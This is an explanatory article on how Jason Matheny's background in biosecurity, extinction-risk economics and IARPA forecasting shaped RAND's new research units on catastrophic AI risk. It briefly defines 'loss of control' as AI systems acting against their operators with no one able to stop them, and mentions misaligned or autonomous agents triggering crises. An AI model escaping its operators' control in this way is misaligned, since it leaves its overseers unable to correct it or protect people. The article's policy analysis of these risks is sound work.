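# How Jason Matheny and his hires from government turned RAND toward catastrophic AI risk

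## RAND and how its research is chosen

RAND is an American nonprofit that researches public policy, mostly for governments and above all for the US federal government. Its subjects range from the defence of air bases to health insurance. It began in 1946 as Project RAND (short for "research and development"), which the US Army Air Forces funded and the Douglas Aircraft Company ran in Santa Monica, California. According to RAND, the project was meant to continue in peacetime the scientific work that civilians had done for the military during the Second World War. In 1948, with support from the Ford Foundation, it left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. Its researchers then helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, and in the 1960s they took up social policy as well. By 2023 RAND had nearly 2,000 employees, about half of them research staff, and annual revenue of over $350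 million. It also has a graduate school and offices in Europe and Australia.

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. He had worked on biosecurity, directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA, which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies), founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and served in the Biden White House. Under him RAND built a large body of work on the worst harms AI might cause, and several of the people who run it also came from government. How much of the change comes from these people rather than from donors, government demand and outside events depends on how RAND decides what to study.

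### Catastrophic risk, misuse, loss of control, effective altruism

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of states or human extinction. In a biological attack, for example, AI would be only one of the causes, since somebody would still have to grow the pathogen and release it. The term excludes biased hiring software, lost jobs and most accidents with self-driving cars, even when they are serious.

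Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system, such as using it to help make a weapon. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. A government can guard the system, screen its users or restrict dangerous materials to prevent misuse, but most of these measures help less if the system itself has gone wrong. Researchers don't always separate the two risks. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) lists both rogue actors who develop new weapons of mass destruction and autonomous agents that trigger crises as misuse risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work). The second risk is a loss of control if nobody meant the agents to trigger a crisis.

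Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Many members give high priority to extinction risks, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. Effective altruism matters to RAND's history because of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker closely tied to the movement. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money. People can worry about engineered pandemics without being effective altruists, and people in biodefence did so long before the movement existed.

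### Who picks the topics

RAND has a matrix structure. Research departments hire and mentor people, and research divisions run the projects, so a researcher in one department can work for several divisions. For example, RAND (2026) lists a summer associate, a doctoral student in astronomy, who belongs to the Engineering and Applied Sciences department and works on a project for Project AIR FORCE, the RAND centre that serves the Air Force. RAND's divisions include one for Army research, one for health, and Global and Emerging Risks (GER), which was created during Matheny's time and does most of RAND's work on catastrophic AI and biological risk.

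Each division sets a general agenda, and researchers propose projects within it and find the money for them. Ideas that no one will fund therefore rarely get far. The funders fall into a few groups.

RAND describes its research topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and some of these requests concern AI. According to RAND (2025), the Army asked how best to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines. The researchers expected trust to be the main difficulty and advised the Army to start the machines on simple tasks, as a unit would with a new recruit. RAND put the study among its highlights of the year. The work came from the Army's request and didn't depend on RAND having a president with strong views about AI.

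About a year into the job, Matheny told the podcast host Jordan Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that sponsors "own the question. We own the results." RAND takes no direction on what an analysis should conclude. Its staff do argue about the question, and Matheny reckoned that "maybe a third of the time" they persuade the sponsor to accept a better one. This is an estimate by RAND's head, not based on a count, so it may well be generous. If it is even roughly right, staff have some say over a project's topic after the sponsor has chosen it.

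Much of RAND's government work comes through its four federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, which are private bodies that do research for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. The federal contracting rule, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, reserves them for special long-term needs that an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. An FFRDC gets access to government data beyond what a normal contractor sees, including sensitive and proprietary data. In exchange, it must work in the public interest, stay objective and independent, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. Three of RAND's centres serve the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security, respectively. The fourth serves the office of the Secretary of Defense (now also called Secretary of War), the Navy, the Marine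 Corps, the joint commands and the defence agencies.

The Army's centre, the RAND Arroyo Center, is the best documented. For fiscal year 2016, according to the U.S. Army's *RAND Arroyo Fiscal 2016 Research Program Guidance* (2015), the process went like this:

1. In April 2015 the Army issued a guidance memorandum, which opened the season for proposals.
2. Officials weighed each proposal by whether the research could influence a formal Army decision or process, whether RAND was able to do it, how much the issue mattered and how likely the study was to fail. Available money counted too.
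3. A committee of Army leaders, with the Under Secretary and the Vice Chief of Staff among its chairs, gave final approval before the fiscal year began.
4. Army commands could pay for extra studies on top of this core programme, up to a ceiling on staff time that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had set.

Little had changed shortly before Matheny arrived. In its Arroyo annual report for 2021, RAND describes a committee, made up entirely of Army officials, that met at least twice a year, reviewed the annual plan and approved individual projects. RAND's managers met with the committee, but the Army had the final say on the programme. A general or a senior civilian official sponsored each project, helped to formulate it, supplied data and reviewed publications for accuracy.

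RAND has more freedom with the rest of its money. It uses its endowment and gifts for projects that are too new, urgent, big or complex for clients to fund, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Individual researchers can have this freedom too. In the interview, Matheny advertised a new fellowship in technology and security policy whose holders would choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and give the rest to analysis for policymakers.

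RAND has long given its researchers this kind of freedom. In its first years, the Air Force let it spend its funding almost entirely as it chose, and Albert Wohlstetter, one of its early strategists, was startled to find it publishing papers on geometry. Matheny thinks the freedom was partly a way to attract very clever people, who then worked on the military's problems.

Whether money comes from donors or the government is only a rough guide to who chose the research topic. Donors have purposes of their own. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that about three-quarters of the contributions it recorded in the fiscal year ending in September 2025 came with donor restrictions, which can limit what the money is for or when RAND may spend it. Government money can also be flexible. When Matheny listed his least constrained funding, he included both foundation grants and work for the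 Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small unit for long-range strategic thinking.

### What a president can change

RAND's president has much less control over its research than the head of a company has over its products. Contracts and grants brought in $426 million of RAND's $556 million in fiscal 2025, and most of that money is for research on questions the funders choose. According to Matheny, those questions come mainly from career civil servants who have spent decades on the same problems and stay when the administration changes. A president who wanted the Army to ask about rogue AI instead of recruitment would have to persuade the Army. RAND's researchers also mostly pick their own projects, with little direction from above.

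Matheny told Schneider that "personnel is policy" and that most of the difference between good and bad projects comes from who works on them. He said RAND's interviewers ask candidates how they have helped a struggling colleague and, for some roles on long-term issues, how they think about compassion towards future generations. The second question is close to a central concern of effective altruism, but someone worried about climate or the national debt could just as well ask it, so it is weak evidence of any particular creed. It does show that the leadership was selecting for outlook as well as skill.

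Matheny can also steer RAND by changing its structure, within limits. He was wary of reorganising the working lives of 2,000 people, since a mistake would be hard to undo. But he counted at least a dozen business and operating models running in parallel at RAND, and thought there was "a ton of room for experimentation". A president can add a centre or division and put new people in charge of it while the Army and Air Force programmes carry on as before.

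RAND's president can also seek gifts and, within the donors' terms, direct the money to subjects that no client has asked about.

This suggests that Matheny's past explains little about the topic of a RAND AI project if a federal sponsor asked the question and a committee of officials approved the project, though it may explain who did the work and how. His past can explain a good deal if a gift paid for the project and people he had recruited chose the topic inside a unit he had created.

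A project's funding shows who was in a position to choose its topic, but finding out who did choose it takes evidence about that project. A donor may have wanted the topic before RAND's leaders did, in which case the leaders contributed mainly by being people the donor trusted. Or a government request may have begun as a suggestion from RAND, which is quite possible when the researchers used to work alongside the officials who now commission them.

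### AI research at RAND in mid-2022

RAND had worked on AI almost since the field began. In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, with Herbert Simon. By the time Matheny arrived, much of RAND's AI work was about defence. In 2018 it had published a paper on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war, so the idea that AI could contribute to a catastrophe was not new there. In 2019 it published a study, required by Congress, of how ready the Defense Department was to use AI. Other projects applied AI to administrative work. In one, highlighted in an annual report for 2021, researchers moved Army contract records to a cloud platform and ran a pilot machine-learning analysis to look for savings. The report's opening letter covers the Army's main concerns that year, including recruitment, sexual assault, Russia, China and Iran,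 but does not mention AI. When Matheny arrived, none of the RAND units that now specialise in catastrophic AI risk existed, and OpenAI would not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

### Main dates, July 2022 to April 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Matheny succeeds Michael Rich, president since 2011 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | RAND publishes its first report on AI and biological attacks; President Biden signs his executive order on AI |
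| December 2023 | Members of the House Science Committee question the quality of RAND's research in a letter to the federal standards institute, NIST |
| January 2024 | RAND publishes the results of its red-team study of AI and biological attacks, in which teams played the attackers |
| May 2024 | RAND publishes its main report on protecting AI models from theft |
| September 2024 | The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee writes to RAND about the executive order |
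| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |
| February 2025 | RAND publishes a paper on the national security problems of artificial general intelligence |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving |
| April 2026 | Auditors sign RAND's accounts for fiscal 2025 |

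## Jason Matheny before RAND: biosecurity, IARPA and the White House

Jason Matheny came to catastrophic risk through public health. He grew up in Louisville, Kentucky, and went to college in Chicago hoping to become an architect and work on affordable housing. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first summer in charge, he saw how deep American poverty went through a side job in social work at Cabrini-Green, a Chicago public housing project. Then, in the school library, he came across a World Bank figure showing that about 2.5 million people, most of them children, were dying every year of diseases that vaccines can prevent, and he switched to public health. He has a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in applied economics from Johns Hopkins University, and an MBA from Duke (RAND, 2022).

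### From India to biosecurity

In 2002 Matheny was in India, working on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus chemically from its known genetic sequence, without a natural sample of the virus. Until then, he told Nesta, a British innovation foundation, he had expected to spend his career in international health. Some of his colleagues had worked for decades to eradicate smallpox, and now it seemed that somebody might one day rebuild that virus too. Public health workers would have to plan for artificial epidemics as well as natural ones.

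Matheny read what he could find about the dangers of biotechnology and kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He emailed Marshall without knowing whether the address was right. Marshall replied and invited him to visit, which was Matheny's introduction to the national security world.

Marshall thought that analysts underestimate how much risk and pain political leaders will accept, and how strangely bureaucracies behave. Matheny applied this to biological weapons in a 2023 interview, published as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser 2023). The Soviet Union developed pathogens that could have spread back to its own population, even though some people take comfort in the idea that no rational state would release one. In his view, each Soviet laboratory wanted prestige, secure jobs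 and interesting problems for its biologists, and the result was an arsenal that made no strategic sense.

He also thinks biological weapons are in one way more dangerous than nuclear ones, because they copy themselves. Infected people spread the weapon further, so a small stock is enough.

### The 2007 paper on human extinction

In 2007 Matheny published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He reviewed the difficulties of studying such risks and, as an example, estimated the cost of stopping an asteroid from ending humanity.

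The argument depends on the difference between a disaster that kills most people and one that kills everyone. In their short 2008 essay *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny argued that humanity would have a good chance of recovering even if 99 percent of people died. Extinction would also prevent every life that would have come afterwards. They quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that some 500 trillion people are still to come if the population stays steady and the species lasts about ten million years. On this view, a very small chance of extinction can matter more than a likely disaster of ordinary size. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit had compared the death of 99 percent of people with the death of everyone. Matheny named the book as his favourite in *How IARPA's Technologies Are Protecting the National Security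 of the United States*, the Computer History Museum's page about a July 2017 event.

Matheny concluded that asteroid defence would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation, which had him on its scientific advisory board. Five steps lead to that figure:

1. An asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, large enough to threaten extinction, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The chance over a century is therefore about one in a million.
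2. Matheny assumed that defences would be 50 percent effective, as AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* notes. They would lower the chance of extinction by one in two million.
3. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and humanity lasts another 1.6 million years, the future holds 16 quadrillion (16 million billion) years of life.
4. One two-millionth of that is 8 billion years of life, which is what the defences save on average.
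5. If they cost $20 billion, each year of life costs $2.50.

Government programmes commonly value a year of life at more than $100,000, as Newberry notes in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). By that standard, asteroid defence would be highly cost-effective.

Newberry's estimate, which builds on Matheny's, is much less favourable. He multiplied the chance of an impact, the deaths it would cause and the chance that early warning would prevent them, then divided the cost of past asteroid searches by the result. For the largest asteroids he took a cost of $600 million and an impact risk of 1 in 1.5 million per century. He assumed a 1 percent chance that such an impact would kill everyone, which, with 100 trillion people still to come, makes an expected loss of one trillion lives. He gave early warning a 5 percent chance of averting the harm. This gives a cost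 of $18,000 per life, about five times that of the best traditional charities, or roughly $240 per year of life, about a hundred times Matheny's figure. If humanity spreads through the solar system, though, the same formula gives some 500 million lives saved per dollar. Newberry treats these extinction figures as a tentative upper bound on the value of the searches, which is sensible given how widely they vary.

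The frequency of large impacts is fairly well known, but there is no comparable record for engineered plagues, which worried Matheny more. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, applies the same sort of calculation to them. It assumes that $250 billion of spending would cut the risk by 1 percent, and that extinction would cost 10 quadrillion years of life. Its three models of the risk range from about 2 extinction events per million centuries to 2 per hundred centuries, so saving a year of life would cost between about 12 cents and $1,600. Even the top of this range is well below what governments pay to save a year of life, but the probabilities are closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

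### Tiny probabilities and future people

*Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, an essay on planetary defence, includes the common objection that cost-benefit methods begin to break down for very improbable catastrophes that could end humanity. If humanity's value is infinite, as one could argue, any chance of saving it, however small, would justify any expense, and there would be no way to choose between two programmes. Matheny avoided this by using finite numbers, but very large finite numbers cause similar problems. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) cites an estimate that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each, which would justify spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy.

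As a more modest fallback, Matheny wrote that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, the usual valuations of a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. Newberry's figures for asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across give a similar answer, without counting future generations or the risk of extinction. Such an impact has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a century and might kill 1.9 billion people, which averages 3,800 deaths a year. Governments will pay around $9 million to prevent one death, so preventing all of these would be worth about $34 billion a year.

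The $2.50 figure depends on counting future generations. The table repeats the calculation with the same $20 billion and one-in-two-million reduction in risk, changing only how much of the future is counted.

| What counts | Years of life at stake | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people for 1.6 million years | 16 quadrillion | $2.50 |
| The same, with a 10 percent risk of extinction from other causes every century | 9 trillion | about $4,400 |
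| Future years discounted by 3 percent a year from the date of impact | 330 billion | about $120,000 |
| Only the people alive when the asteroid hits | 247 billion | about $160,000 |

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that calculations like Matheny's overestimate the size of the future. His *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) lists three errors: treating risk over all time as if it were the risk in one period, ignoring the background risk that something else ends humanity, and neglecting changes in population. With a background extinction risk of 10 percent per century, humanity can expect to last about nine more centuries, not 16,000. An odd consequence is that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should value removing any one danger. Thorstad believes that correcting these errors may threaten the case for giving extinction risk priority.

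The usual reply is that humanity might reach a state in which the risk of extinction is close to zero. Even a 1 percent chance of such a state lasting 1.6 million years would add 16,000 years to the expected future. Without this reply, asteroid defence is still worth its cost after the correction, since $4,400 is far less than governments pay for a year of life, but its lead over other causes, such as vaccines for poor countries, would be much smaller.

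Counting future people is a harder problem for the paper. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises the question of who is harmed when people are never born. If nobody is, only those who die count. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* roughly estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose about 32 years each, or 247 billion years of life in all. Counting only those years, asteroid defence against extinction costs about $160,000 per year of life saved, more than the usual government benchmark.

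Discounting has a similar effect. Economists usually value future benefits less than present ones, but Matheny did not apply the standard discounts. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about 33 years of the present. Parfit and many other philosophers argue that a death in two hundred years is no less bad because of its date. I find this persuasive for lives, but less so for money, which people could invest in the meantime.

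Whether to count future people matters less for engineered pandemics, because the risk may be much larger. Even if only living people count, the $250 billion biosecurity programme costs between about $5,000 and $200,000 per year of life saved under the first of the 2017 paper's three models. Ćirković and his co-authors also argued that most measures against extinction protect people from smaller disasters too, so they deserve support however much anyone worries about extinction. Their list included safeguards on gene synthesis equipment, better disease surveillance and taking nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert.

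In the same 2008 essay, Matheny and his co-authors put the risk from each natural hazard at less than one in 100 million per year and judged human-made risks more serious. They thought engineered pathogens might be worse than nuclear war, because the knowledge and equipment are easier to get. They mentioned computing only among the more distant threats, since advances in neuroscience and computation might improve cognition and so speed up the invention of weapons. They did not discuss AI systems that escape human control.

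### The forecasting tournament at IARPA

From 2009 to 2010, Matheny was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extinction risks. At about the same time he joined IARPA, where he first worked on better ways to detect biological weapons. He later headed its Office for Anticipating Surprise and directed the agency from 2015 to 2018.

IARPA copies the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It hires programme managers for a few years, gives them a budget and lets them choose risky problems with large rewards. Several research teams compete on the same measures, and the agency stops paying those that fall behind. Matheny said in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* that such a project should have roughly a 5 to 50 percent chance of success.

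His best-known programme was Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE, which tested ways of forecasting world events. He became interested in forecasting after reading *Expert Political Judgment* by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had tracked forecasts for 20 years and found that many were barely better than chance. Almost nobody was spending money on improving forecasts, although Matheny thought that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost trillions of dollars and that even a one-point gain in accuracy on such decisions would therefore be worth tens of billions.

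IARPA compared forecasting methods in a tournament where teams forecast the same real events, using human judgment, machine learning or both. It then checked the forecasts against what happened. Tens of thousands of people made millions of judgments. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. Someone who gave a 70 percent chance to an event that happened scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49.

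Matheny reported that the plain average of a large pool of people's forecasts beat the deliberations of a group of assessed experts. He also reported that giving more weight to people with a good record, or averaging only the most consistent "superforecasters", did a little better, but that picking the single best forecaster did not work well. He ran the programme and had reasons to praise it, but the forecasts were scored against what happened.

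He explained why averaging works by splitting each judgment into the truth, a random error and a systematic bias. Suppose a country will carry out 20 missile tests next year, and five analysts guess 12, 17, 19, 26 and 31. Their errors average almost 6, but the mean of their guesses is 21, which is off by only 1 because the high and low guesses mostly cancel out. The analyst who guessed 19 was just as close, but nobody could have known beforehand which analyst that would be.

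If all five had read the same alarming report and each guessed 10 higher, the mean would be 31, and averaging would not reduce the shared error. Averaging reduces bias only when people use different sources and think about the problem differently, so that their biases differ. Matheny said this finding about diverse teams had shaped how he leads.

Thousands of intelligence analysts used crowd forecasting tools inside the agencies from about 2009 to 2019. An analyst could see, for instance, whether colleagues thought conflict in Kashmir was becoming more likely, and why. Matheny said the effort lapsed because managers had little reason to protect it, since nobody likes having their work graded. British intelligence still had a version, Cosmic Bazaar, when he spoke to Statecraft, and RAND now has its own Forecasting Initiative.

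### Questions about theft and regret

Agencies on the DARPA model judge proposals by the Heilmeier questions, a standard list that covers what a project is trying to do, what is new about it, who would care, and its risks, cost, duration and tests of success. Matheny thought the list had gaps. Nobody had to ask whether the work would happen anyway, or what an adversary would do in response. At IARPA he added questions along these lines:

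- How long would a major rival state need to weaponise the technology after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources that Al Qaeda had in the 2000s need?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, would we regret having developed it? Which advantages of being first would last?
- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme, and how could IARPA make that less likely?
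- Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
- Can we design the technology so that it is harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- What could a red team (a group told to think like an adversary in order to find weaknesses) do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would we respect?

The question about theft came from experience. Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance that somebody would steal a given classified technology. He said people who work behind guards, gates and special rooms tend to trust them too much, although such protections have often failed.

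His standard example of a missed chance was the DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes genetic material to order. Nobody asked during its development whether engineers could build in security. Matheny now believes that someone could recreate smallpox with commercially available machines for under $100,000. In one interview he added that they would also need technical training, which universities provide. He also urged care with cyberweapons in that interview, because the United States is more open than its rivals and has more targets.

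He gave no example of a programme that the questions stopped, so it is hard to tell how much they changed IARPA's spending. They do show that he habitually assumed an enemy would probably get hold of a successful technology. He also thought centres like RAND could play the enemy who had stolen it. Research agencies already hired such centres to check whether a programme worked, but rarely asked them to do this.

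### What he said about AI

By the end of 2016 Matheny's three main worries about defence technology were AI, biotechnology and cyber technology, according to Eaves (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He still put biology first. At the Computer History Museum in July 2017 he said that biological risks kept him up at night, and that the project he most wanted to succeed was IARPA's biosecurity work. His favourite piece of advice was the "MaxiPOK" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

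In March 2018 Matheny played down the idea of a hostile superintelligence, saying at an event that he was much less worried about "Terminator" scenarios, sentience or self-determination than about badly engineered systems that could fail by accident or under attack (Nextgov, *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He worried that machine learning was brittle, listed simple tricks that could fool it, and wanted the field to adopt cybersecurity's practice of red-teaming.

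Matheny knew the arguments about more extreme risks. As IARPA's director he visited the Future of Humanity Institute to discuss AI safety and other topics, and the institute had been advising IARPA on existential risk. In 2016 he gave a talk on government science at an effective altruism conference (Matheny 2016). As a public official speaking to a trade audience, he may have had reasons to avoid subjects that sounded like science fiction. But his public concern in 2018 was with unreliable software and the people who might attack it, rather than with loss of control.

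Matheny sounded different five years later. In June 2023, shortly after many leading AI researchers had signed a statement calling AI an extinction risk, he told Schneider that how much they agreed was "pretty stunning". He noted that they disagreed about the timing and the mechanism, which might be cyberweapons, bioweapons, disinformation or the misalignment of AI systems (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Schneider objected that the man behind the forecasting tournaments should not simply defer to experts. Matheny answered that the tournaments had shown only that expertise doesn't always follow the usual credentials, not that it is worthless. Since nobody could give precise probabilities, he favoured steps that would help in many scenarios, such as safety testing, laboratory security and caution in releasing code that no one can take back.

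Matheny told Nesta that he doubted tools like ChatGPT posed an existential risk in their current form, though they might make cyberweapons and possibly bioweapons easier to build. He thought most of the danger would come from later systems. He had been concerned about AI well before ChatGPT, but he began discussing misalignment in public only as the technology and expert opinion changed. His reasoning about extinction dates from 2007 or earlier, before the term "effective altruism" was coined.

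### CSET, the White House and the move to RAND

In 2018 Congress appointed Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. After leaving IARPA he founded CSET, a Georgetown think tank that advises policymakers on AI and other new technologies. Open Philanthropy provided the founding money, so it had already backed an institution of his before he joined RAND. Matheny recalled that CSET hired RAND staff and made its reports look like RAND's, down to the font. As an example of CSET's work, RAND chose *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, which is about misuse of AI.

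Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and stayed until June 2022. He dealt with the security side of new technology, both for the Office of Science and Technology Policy and for the National Security Council. He remembered officials there making some of the country's most consequential decisions while short of sleep and food, with little time to read. A coordinated intelligence estimate took months, and he would have liked a quick crowd forecast of the likely results of each option.

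RAND announced Matheny's appointment on June 7, 2022. The search committee had considered about 200 people and consulted staff, clients, grantmakers and donors. Michael Leiter, the board's chair, cited Matheny's vision, intellectual leadership, research experience, innovative mindset and long use of RAND's research in government. He did not mention extinction or AI among his reasons. The board certainly knew Matheny's record, but nothing in its public explanation suggests that it wanted RAND to turn towards catastrophic risk.

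### His priorities in August 2022

Matheny set out four broad priorities for the next 20 years and beyond in the RAND profile that August.

Matheny said that some technologies were potentially very destructive and that the world lacked good ways to defend against them or govern them. His example was biological, and he did not mention AI in this passage. Synthesising a new virus from scratch costs $100,000, he said, and developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion, so the attacker has a 10,000-to-1 cost advantage. The comparison is lopsided because it sets the price of making a virus against the whole cost of developing a medical product, and an attacker would also need skill and a way to spread the virus. Still, a defender who has to develop a new vaccine for each new virus is clearly at a disadvantage.

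Matheny wanted RAND to understand China's political, military and economic plans as well as it had once understood the Soviet Union's. The following year he counted about 30 China specialists at RAND, compared with just under 100 Soviet specialists at the height of the Cold War. He told Schneider that a shortage of flexible money was one of the limits, because the government pays for military analysis of China much more readily than for studies of its bureaucracy. He also connects autocracy with catastrophe. He told Nesta that democracies blunder all the time but have tended to avoid disasters on the scale of China's Great Leap Forward, in which a few autocrats' decisions killed tens of millions.

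He said that a large share of Americans had fallen behind in income, education, health and opportunity, and he also listed climate change, ageing and the cost of chronic illness. RAND had worked on many of these subjects for decades.

Before Matheny arrived, RAND was already studying what it calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts and analysis in public life. Matheny called it one of the true existential risks to democracy, because voters and politicians need a common way to agree on facts.

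Someone who read only this list would not have predicted a large programme on AI. The clearest sign of his older concerns came at the end of the profile, when he said he hoped future historians would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". A reduction of .00000001 percent is one chance in ten billion. On average, it would save less than one life among the 8 billion people alive today, but 1.6 million of the 16 quadrillion years of life in the asteroid calculation, or about 20,000 lifetimes of 80 years.

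## The new division and the people hired to run it

In June 2023 Jordan Schneider asked Matheny what he would study if he could run his own RAND research group for a year. Schneider and Hauser report that Matheny chose guardrails for AI and synthetic biology, like the controls that let countries use nuclear energy while limiting nuclear weapons. His four priorities of August 2022 had barely touched on AI. Without catastrophic risks to worry about, he said, he would spend more time on how to improve analysis and decisions, and he would love to see more forecasting tournaments like IARPA's. RAND now has a centre for AI and biosecurity and a forecasting initiative, both in the new Global and Emerging Risks division (GER).

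These units closely match the president's interests. But ChatGPT was seven months old when he gave the interview, and many other institutions were also turning to AI. The backgrounds of GER's leaders and how they chose their subjects help show how much the people in the division shaped it.

### How the division came together

RAND's description of GER gives no founding date, but the division's first parts date from about 2023. RAND calls the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center its "inaugural centers". In June 2023 RAND was already recruiting for a fellowship with almost the same name as TASP. Sella Nevo, who directs the centre that succeeded both, recalled in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (July 2026) that the team had started testing AI models three years earlier.

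TASP, under Jeff Alstott, worked on AI policy. The Meselson Center is named after Matthew Meselson, a biologist who urged Henry Kissinger and President Nixon to support a ban on biological weapons. It handled biosecurity and AI security, which means protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Matheny told Schneider that AI, cyberweapons and biology all involve things that can copy themselves and perhaps change themselves, so harm grows faster than people expect.

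The two centres merged into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) some time between April 2025, when Alstott was still running TASP, and March 2026. According to a RAND job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, the merged centre had grown to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years. That is under 4 percent of RAND's workforce.

CAST works on eight subjects: AI and biology, AI security, resilience to biological disasters, computing power for advanced AI, electricity for AI, technology law and policy, AI programs that could speed up CAST's own research, and "mirror life" (possible organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants). CAST's researchers start much of this work themselves and donors pay for it, so the leaders' own interests could easily shape the agenda.

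GER has five other main units, according to RAND:

- The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, under Joel Predd, studies what artificial general intelligence would mean for national security and relations between states.
- The RAND China Research Center, under Jude Blanchette, covers China's internal politics, economy, population, environment, diplomacy and science.
- The Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy, under Miranda Priebe, is about the overall aims of American foreign policy and the means of reaching them.
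- The RAND Forecasting Initiative, under Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo, helps researchers and officials to estimate the chances of future events.
- The Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition, under Nidhi Kalra, takes a longer view than most policy research. It existed long before Matheny came, so GER gathered up old work as well as starting new work.

Only two of the six units are mainly about AI. The China centre addresses Matheny's complaint that the government rarely pays for studies of China's bureaucracy. He thought RAND's most important research on the Soviet Union was about how the Kremlin made decisions, and he wanted to know where Xi Jinping gets his information about new threats and risks. RAND's *International Chairs* describes the centre's task as building expertise on China's decision-making and on non-military competition.

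GER's official mission covers "challenges to civilization and global security", including AI, biological threats, climate change and competition between great powers. Matan Chorev, who now heads the division, told RAND in August 2026 that he takes inspiration from RAND's first years, when nobody yet knew what nuclear weapons would mean for the world. He considers it an important difference that governments controlled nuclear technology but don't control AI.

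A 24-person board advises the division on its plans and research priorities. Chuck Hagel, a former defense secretary, chairs it, and most of the other members are investors or company executives. RAND's May 2026 list of members also includes a television producer and a fertility doctor, but nobody whose title suggests expertise in AI or biosecurity. A board like this can make introductions and perhaps help raise money, but it probably didn't supply the ideas about catastrophic AI risk.

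### How TASP picked its subjects

On Schneider's podcast, ChinaTalk, Alstott described TASP's mission as "beat China and don't die". He put the staff at 50 to 100, depending on how you count. The merged CAST later had about 75 full-time staff, so his higher figure probably included part-timers, fellows and people TASP borrowed from the rest of RAND.

Alstott said TASP tried to guess what policymakers would ask in six months or six years and have the answer ready. In his view, analysis mainly makes a policy easier to adopt, by helping an official choose or by giving the official an argument that persuades others. When several other think tanks took up a subject, TASP would leave it to them and find another. Alstott credited this approach to the biologist E. O. Wilson, who told young people that they could join a fray or make their own, though effective altruists also favour neglected problems.

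His example was a study of electricity for AI, which shows how a project could start without a sponsor's question:

1. AI companies had begun to complain that the American grid would run short of power. The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's computing power for the most advanced AI, and Alstott expected new chips to go abroad if there was no electricity for them at home.
2. He put together a team of RAND researchers who knew about energy and others who knew about AI computing.
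3. The team listed the energy measures that a president could take without new laws and estimated how many gigawatts each would add.
4. It ranked the measures by gigawatts, whatever their politics. Rules that would let owners upgrade existing power plants and use them better came out far ahead of fixing the shortage of gas turbines.

The work took about a year, and TASP was briefing policymakers before the report came out. Alstott clearly chose the topic himself, which he could do because he had flexible money and a staff. But he got the idea from the companies, and he chose it because he expected the government to need it. More American data centres would help the country stay ahead of China, but if advanced AI is as dangerous as Matheny fears, they could also bring the danger sooner. TASP's motto covers both staying ahead and avoiding the danger, without settling which should take priority.

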